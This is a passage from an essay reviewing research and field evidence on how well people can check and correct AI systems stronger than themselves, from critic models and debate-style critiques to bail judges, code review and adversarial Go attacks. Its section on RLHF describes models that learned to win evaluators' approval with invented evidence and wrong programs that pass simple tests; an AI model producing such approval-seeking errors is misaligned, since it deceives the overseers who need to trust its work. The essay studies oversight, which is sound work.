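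McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second annotators who rated "flawless" answers without critiques did so in 6% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group and false critiques may have persuaded some reviewers. Still, the first annotators had probably missed many flaws.

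Later results on *FindTheFlaws* indicate that models have become better at finding errors since 2024. The larger limitation is that a person had planted or already noticed every bug in the two main tests, so the tests can't show whether critiques help people confirm bugs that no person would have found. McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a model on the assisted reviews. They warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

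### Judging a critique of a critique

If a critique is hard to check, another critic could comment on it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating this step, on the theory that each further level is easier to judge. At the first level, a person compares two answers to a question and then gives their own answer. At the second, they also see two critiques, each comparing those two answers. At the third, they also see two critiques of the critiques.

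In the first experiments, people judged the work of other people. Thirty-two graduates worked on five tasks with 64 multiple-choice questions each, and had up to 20 minutes per question. The table gives their accuracy in percent. Someone who judges a critique benefits from work that several others have already done, so the last two columns show majority votes that took a similar amount of effort to judging critiques.

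| Task | Answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Vote among people answering alone | Vote among people judging answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Puzzles with figures | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

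Accuracy rose with each level, and people also became more confident. On four of the five tasks, they took less time to judge critiques than to answer alone. But judging critiques was hardly more accurate than a vote among people who had judged answers. The largest gain was 4 points in mathematics, or less than three questions.

The researchers then asked the same people to judge AI models that outperformed them. The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. They answered harder mathematics questions and an exam for students of English, and wrote their own critiques. In each cell of the next table, the first number is people's accuracy and the second is the AI's accuracy at the same level.

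| Task and model | Answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 / 46.1 | 53.1 / 47.7 | 56.3 / 50.8 | 54.7 / – |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 / 63.3 | 68.8 / 61.7 | 70.3 / 64.1 | 65.6 / – |
| English, 7B | 34.4 / 52.3 | 59.4 / 61.7 | 67.2 / 64.8 | 64.1 / – |
| English, 72B | 34.4 / 65.6 | 67.2 / 65.6 | 64.1 / 68.0 | 71.9 / – |

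People scored much higher once they saw the AI's work, but they could have got most of that gain by copying it. The stronger evidence is that they beat the AI's own judgement in six of the eight comparisons, even though they were worse than the AI at answering the questions. Their largest lead was 7 points, between four and five questions out of 64, so no single comparison is conclusive.

The evidence that each level is easier than the last is weaker. In three of the four settings, people did worse at the third level than at the second. Their confidence didn't reliably track their accuracy either. With the larger model's English answers, people's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1% when they moved from judging answers to judging critiques, while their confidence stayed at about 3.9 out of 5. They did get faster, taking about 15 minutes to judge critiques compared with 22 to answer alone.

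Wen, Lou and colleagues also excluded every question that a model had always or never answered correctly. A question that the AI always gets wrong is a hard test of oversight, because the person sees two wrong answers and critiques that probably endorse one of them. In a separate test without people, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model comparing two wrong answers reached the right answer only about 1% of the time. People might do better, but these experiments excluded the questions that could show whether they do.

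### What the evaluators already knew

People working with a model can score higher than either would alone, even if they never judge the model's work. They only have to answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest that this explains some of the success in the trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model outscored both the model and people working alone.

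They reanalysed 399 attempts at the trial's exam questions. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and participants who sent no messages did best. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This is consistent with the simple strategy but doesn't prove it, since people may also ask more about harder questions. The strategy can't explain the gains on questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full. On those questions, the number of messages made no significant difference.

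The gain from this strategy shrinks as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model's accuracy is a on both those questions and the rest. Together they score k + (1 − k)·a, which is k·(1 − a) more than the model alone. If the person knows 20% of the answers, they add 8 points to a model that scores 60%, but only 1 point to one that scores 95%. They also catch none of the model's errors on questions they can't answer.

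Recchia and colleagues then tried questions that participants were unlikely to know, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers. People who didn't read the arguments got 69% right, significantly less than the 75% the model scored alone. People who read them got 73%, not significantly different from the model.

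### Research that strengthened a wrong belief

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to outside sources. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final estimates. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

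GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who received its research questions got 73% right, and the others got 74%. The difference was not significant, and neither group did better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers. At 20 minutes a question, the research would have taken each participant about 16 hours.

One reason was the quality of the help. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

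The other problem was how people interpreted what they found. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

People can reasonably become more confident in an AI's answer when their research turns up nothing against it. Suppose someone thinks the AI has a 75% chance of being right. Their research has a 20% chance of exposing a wrong answer and never counts against a right one. If they find nothing, they should raise their estimate to 79%, because that result is a little more likely when the AI is right. If they discover that the AI is wrong, they should lower it to zero. Since they discover this for 20% of wrong answers,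 their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 63%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing.

A developer who collected only the final verdicts for training would see that people had spent 20 minutes checking each answer and had become more confident in it. The verdicts would look more reliable than quick reactions, but many would mostly repeat the model's answer.

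Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help on questions with two possible answers, using models from 2023, and they caution that stronger methods or expert judges might do better. They recommend comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answer. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than when they saw only a frontier model's answer and its argument for it.

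### Dividing the work between people and AI

If people and the AI make different mistakes, an overseer can ask people to judge only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. Researchers call it complementarity when the combination outperforms both the people and the AI, but this is not the usual outcome. A 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that people working with an AI better than themselves typically did worse than the AI alone.

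Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, achieved complementarity on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. People and an AI checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among people raised their accuracy to 80.6%, still well below the AI's.

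The AI rated each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of ratings that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This is encouraging, because people who were clearly worse overall still improved the result. But they never saw the sentences on which the AI was confident, and the percentages imply that these contained about 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes. Having people review those sentences too would not have helped, since the AI was more accurate than they were when its confidence was high.

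Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared a condition without help to nine that showed different parts of the AI's work, including search results, quotations from sources, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Only showing search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help.

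Separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong shows why. With the quotations alone, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. With the quotations, reasoning and verdict together, accuracy reached 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong, so people gained nothing overall. People still relied too much on the AI when its confidence was added to this display, and also when they saw only its verdict and confidence. Opposing arguments from the AI, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor misled them.

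People are tempted to stop checking when a critique gives a verdict, but a quotation lets them judge for themselves. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that some AI judges checked less once a critic had responded. So the best critique for a person may be one that points to evidence without declaring the answer wrong.

In a further round, a majority vote among people who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, up from 89.3% earlier. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Practice certainly mattered by the last round, when individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working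 alone.

It is doubtful that these gains extend to other tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a follow-up from 2026, explains that complementarity requires people and AI to make different errors, and a way to exploit the difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found little of either. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could raise the AI's accuracy by at most 8.9 points. Simply combining their judgements added 0.4 points.

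### Training a model to win approval

In all these experiments, people's judgements did not affect the model's answers. During training, the model changes in response to people's judgements, so it may learn to produce exactly the errors they miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when people have too little time to check the answers properly.

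The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code.

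For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, the other on people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question. For programming, they had no such data, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. The table gives percentages, and its last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

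| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

People approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers hardly rose. In the second row, more of their judgements were then wrong than right. A developer who measured progress by approval would have concluded that all three models improved.

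The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward are therefore a more likely cause of the misleading answers than reinforcement learning in general.

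The trained models' errors were harder to see. On the reading task, the models had invented evidence before training too, but afterwards it was more convincing, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while a program from before training, also wrong, passed 58.3% but had an error that evaluators could easily locate. None of this requires an intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever evaluators approve, and they approve an answer whose error they miss just as they would a correct one.

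The programming result is partly due to the experiment's design, because evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests and the reward trained the model to pass simple tests. The reading results are stronger evidence, because both reward models had learned from real people's judgements. The experiments again used time limits to simulate a lack of ability, and the models were small even for 2024.

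Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activity. The method they used had detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on their own model. Success on deliberately built examples may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect errors that arise from ordinary training.

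Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that few studies had tested AI assistance on subtle, misleading errors. They name as an exception the study by Saunders and colleagues, which used summaries containing flaws that people had written by hand. Annotators found 45% of those flaws with an AI critic's help. A model that has trained against its judges may produce flaws that are harder to find than these.

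## Field evidence on reviewing and overriding stronger systems

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers had an answer key and could count how many corrections were right. Courts, hospitals and software companies have no answer key, and the corrector's decision often determines which outcomes anyone sees.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and prior arrests, then recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those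 it recommended releasing.

These judges' overrides are easier to assess than most corrections because the law gives them a single aim, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested again before trial. The judges have no authority to pursue other goals, such as punishing someone who won't admit guilt. A judge may still prefer to release more or fewer people than the algorithm recommends, so the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

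By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. Overall, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

Most of the judges made worse predictions than a simple algorithm that added up points for a short list of characteristics. The judges could see everything the algorithm used, as well as information it did not use, including a detailed description of the charges and any warnings from court staff about mental illness or threats to a witness.

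The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who had similar records. Experience, political affiliation and legal training didn't distinguish the two groups. The only clear difference was that former police officers were less likely to beat the algorithm.

The better and weaker judges did differ in how they used the extra information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other information they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became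 more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

A developer who wanted to use overrides to improve the algorithm would therefore need to know which judges' overrides to use. This is possible in principle, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too. But even with about 600 cases per judge on average, the researchers considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to show reliably how well a particular judge performed. Few people who correct an AI will have a record that long with known outcomes.

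### Outcomes that nobody observes

If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime, which is the information needed to tell whether the override was right. Depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues used the court's method of assigning cases to narrow this range. Judges worked in shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random, and different judges saw similar groups of people. Some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released every defendant.

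The rate among the people they released was 15.9%, so the judges had tended to detain people who were less risky than the ones they let go. Since they released 83% of defendants, the two figures imply a misconduct rate of about 9% for the other 17%. That number is very uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. The main result is more reliable, since it hardly changed when the researchers extended the trend in other ways, and a more cautious method still put at least 87% of judges below the algorithm.

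Overrides can also reflect pressures unrelated to the case. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three economists, reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because they changed the consequences a judge could face for a decision. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can presumably share the blame if the release goes wrong.

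Agreement with a system is therefore no more reliable a signal than disagreement. A learner that assumed every accepted recommendation was correct would partly be learning when judges felt vulnerable to blame.

Medical records have the same gap, because a slow-growing tumour may go unnoticed for years after a doctor decides against a biopsy that an AI recommended. Angelova and colleagues summarise several studies of doctors who depart from advice, and the findings are mixed. Abaluck and colleagues found in 2021 that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not make radiologists'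 decisions more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

The first two of these studies concern written guidelines, and the third predates current diagnostic models. But the radiologists' result fits the bail study in one respect: what people can add to a prediction depends on whether they know something relevant that the system doesn't.

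### The person's skill decides whether the combination helps

The bail judges were not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Recchia and colleagues cite, pooled 106 experiments comparing people, an AI and the two together on the same task. The tasks had known answers, so the experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

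The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by about half a standard deviation. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse by about the same amount. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the studies mostly tested whether people knew when to overrule it.

One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks, and its AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks shown here.

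| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people followed the AI often enough to raise their accuracy by 14 points, but their overrides left them 4 points below the AI alone. On the birds, their overrides were very good. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Another possibility is that people and the AI tended to misidentify different birds, while people found nearly all the fake reviews difficult. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is right.

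Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation is a common remedy, but it made no significant difference across the experiments. These were published between 2020 and mid-2023, however, before most of the work on written critiques by language models. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, as the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind later did. Those three showed a gain on average, but it could have been due to chance.

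### Code review when output doubles

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request. A colleague reads it and may ask for revisions before merging it into the shared code. This code review is probably the largest organised system of correction that AI output now passes through. It also shows what happens when correctors may be able to find the faults but don't have time to look.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

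The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
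| Received a comment written by a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Human reviewers commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, because the total number had tripled. But each pull request was much less likely to get a human comment, and the typical one had grown from 35 lines to 61.

He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like reviewers having a fixed amount of attention than a fall in the number of faults. An approval without comment is as ambiguous as the functions the reviewer left unmarked in the earlier example. A model trained on this record would receive fewer objections per change and might appear to be improving.

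### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company and did not rise when individual developers started using AI. It should have risen if reviewers were letting through more faulty code. Developers were also not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because a surge of code that crashed immediately would have shown up in the revert rate. But people can't revert a fault until someone notices it, so the revert rate depends on both how many faults there are and how many of them are found.

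Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and people notice and revert 40% of these, or 20 changes. If the number of faults doubled to 100, but people understood less of the code and noticed only 20%, they would still revert 20 changes, even though the number of undetected faults had risen from 30 to 80.

Other evidence in the data is mixed. Developers' output of bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for their output overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes cleared up old problems that nobody had had time for or repaired new ones that the AI had introduced. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. Reverts also don't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

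Human attention also seems to be uneven in public projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests by AI agents were merged faster on average than those by people, though most agents' changes attracted more comments. The paper suggests that agents may get narrower tasks. By contrast, He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month and found that those written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

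*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. These findings are consistent if AI-generated code gets either close attention or almost none. Corrections to the reviewed code would then be a poor guide to the faults in the rest.

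### Testing whether people still understand the work

AI companies face the same pressure in their own research. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI employee, who posts under the name roon, described having no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read the work of another.

Relying on AI may also make people worse at correcting it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If the effect lasts, the gap between a system and its reviewers could widen even without improvements to the system.

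Scalable oversight protocols such as debate, described in earlier sections, are supposed to help with this. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI company has been documented using them in production. The companies may use them without publishing this, and they certainly use simpler kinds of automated review, but outsiders currently have no field data on whether the protocols work.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the reviewers' understanding instead. In a comprehension audit, an independent expert picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it. They must explain, without help from an AI, its design, how the software behaves and how they reached their conclusions. If nobody can, the company must pause that research and any release that depends on it until someone understands it.

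The company would only need to audit a random sample of its projects. If a quarter of them would fail an audit, the chance that 17 randomly chosen audits find no failures is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, getting that chance below 1% takes 90 audits.

No company has tried the proposed audits. Their appeal is that an auditor can discover that nobody understands a program without having to know whether it is correct. But people can understand a design well and still miss an error in it. The audits also don't require researchers to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because hardly anyone can. So they would test whether people are in a position to correct the code around a model, but would reveal much less about the model itself.

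### Experts who already know the question

Research is hard to correct because it often has no answer key and few people are qualified to judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so were about as well qualified as possible, reviewed the results.

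The agents handled the engineering without help, fixing broken servers, running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

These agents therefore did not outperform their correctors on research judgement. The study is still useful here because it records what happened to the corrections the agents received as they worked. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to have other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later found.

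One agent looked for a way to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. After a few of its ideas failed, the agent concluded that the model's internal workings offered no advantage for this. The expert called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had already objected that the failure of six hand-designed measures doesn't show that nothing would work.

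The agents responded to such objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should have designed better experiments or started again. The resulting papers were more honest but no more interesting, and the caveats made them harder to read. The agents resembled the models in *Feedback Friction* that kept their wrong answers after clear feedback, except that the agents did make the smallest change that answered the criticism.

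The human experts contributed mainly by judging how serious each fault was. The AI reviews had listed the most damaging faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The most useful thing a good corrector knows is which faults justify abandoning the project, and a list of valid criticisms can leave that out.

It is less clear how far the AI reviewers' judgement can be trusted. The agents' own reviewer correctly rejected every draft, so the study can't show whether it would have recognised a good paper. The human reviewers also had biases, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. This kind of review doesn't scale either, because each one needed a specialist who already knew the problem, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

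### What a proof checker replaces

Mathematicians can fully automate part of the reviewer's job. When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check every step against the rules of logic. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, the program rejects the proof, however plausible the step looks and however long or advanced the proof is. The check is the same whether the proof's author is a student or a system better than any living mathematician.

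Without such a check, reviewing is slow. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an OpenAI model's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Later in the year, an unreleased version of Astra produced the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI says each result solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. According to the company's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated them into formal proofs.

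A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negatives. A theorem about differences may therefore not mean what a mathematician would assume. Someone could also define a class of objects so strictly that no such object exists. Any claim about all members of that class is then true, and the checker will accept a proof of it.

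Checking the statement is usually far easier than checking the proof. A theorem and its definitions may fill a page when the proof fills a hundred. People are also more likely to remain able to check the statement when an AI outperforms them, because they need to understand the question but not how the AI answered it. The shop owner who asked for a list of overdue invoices was in a similar position, but she had no checker to guarantee the rest.

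The formal proof and the readable manuscript are also separate documents, so a checker can accept the proof even if there are mistakes in the manuscript, which most mathematicians will learn from.

Scientific American reports that experts spent the days after OpenAI's announcement going through the nearly 250-page paper. They said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, which contradicted the company's initial claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. This objection doesn't concern the proofs' logic, so it would hold even if they were flawless. The experts needed to know the recent literature to raise it, but they didn't need to be able to find the proofs themselves.

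### Blunders in Go that amateurs can see

Go programs have played better than the best people for about a decade, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) showed that an amateur may still have something to teach them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

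The attacker was not a good player in the ordinary sense. It led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounded them. KataGo played as if the stones were safe until it was too late to save them. A reasonably experienced amateur can see the danger and avert it. Strong human players also learned the attack and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

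This is the best case for a corrector, because the fault is plain once someone has exposed it, people can supply the right move, and the result of the game proves them right. KataGo's developers therefore added positions from such games to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training against a series of new attackers, and replacing the program's neural network with one of a different design.

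Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three defences. Most of the reliable attacks were further variations on surrounding a ring of stones. An amateur who has lost a ring once will watch for the next one, even if it has a different shape, but the program did not learn that general rule from thousands of corrected examples.
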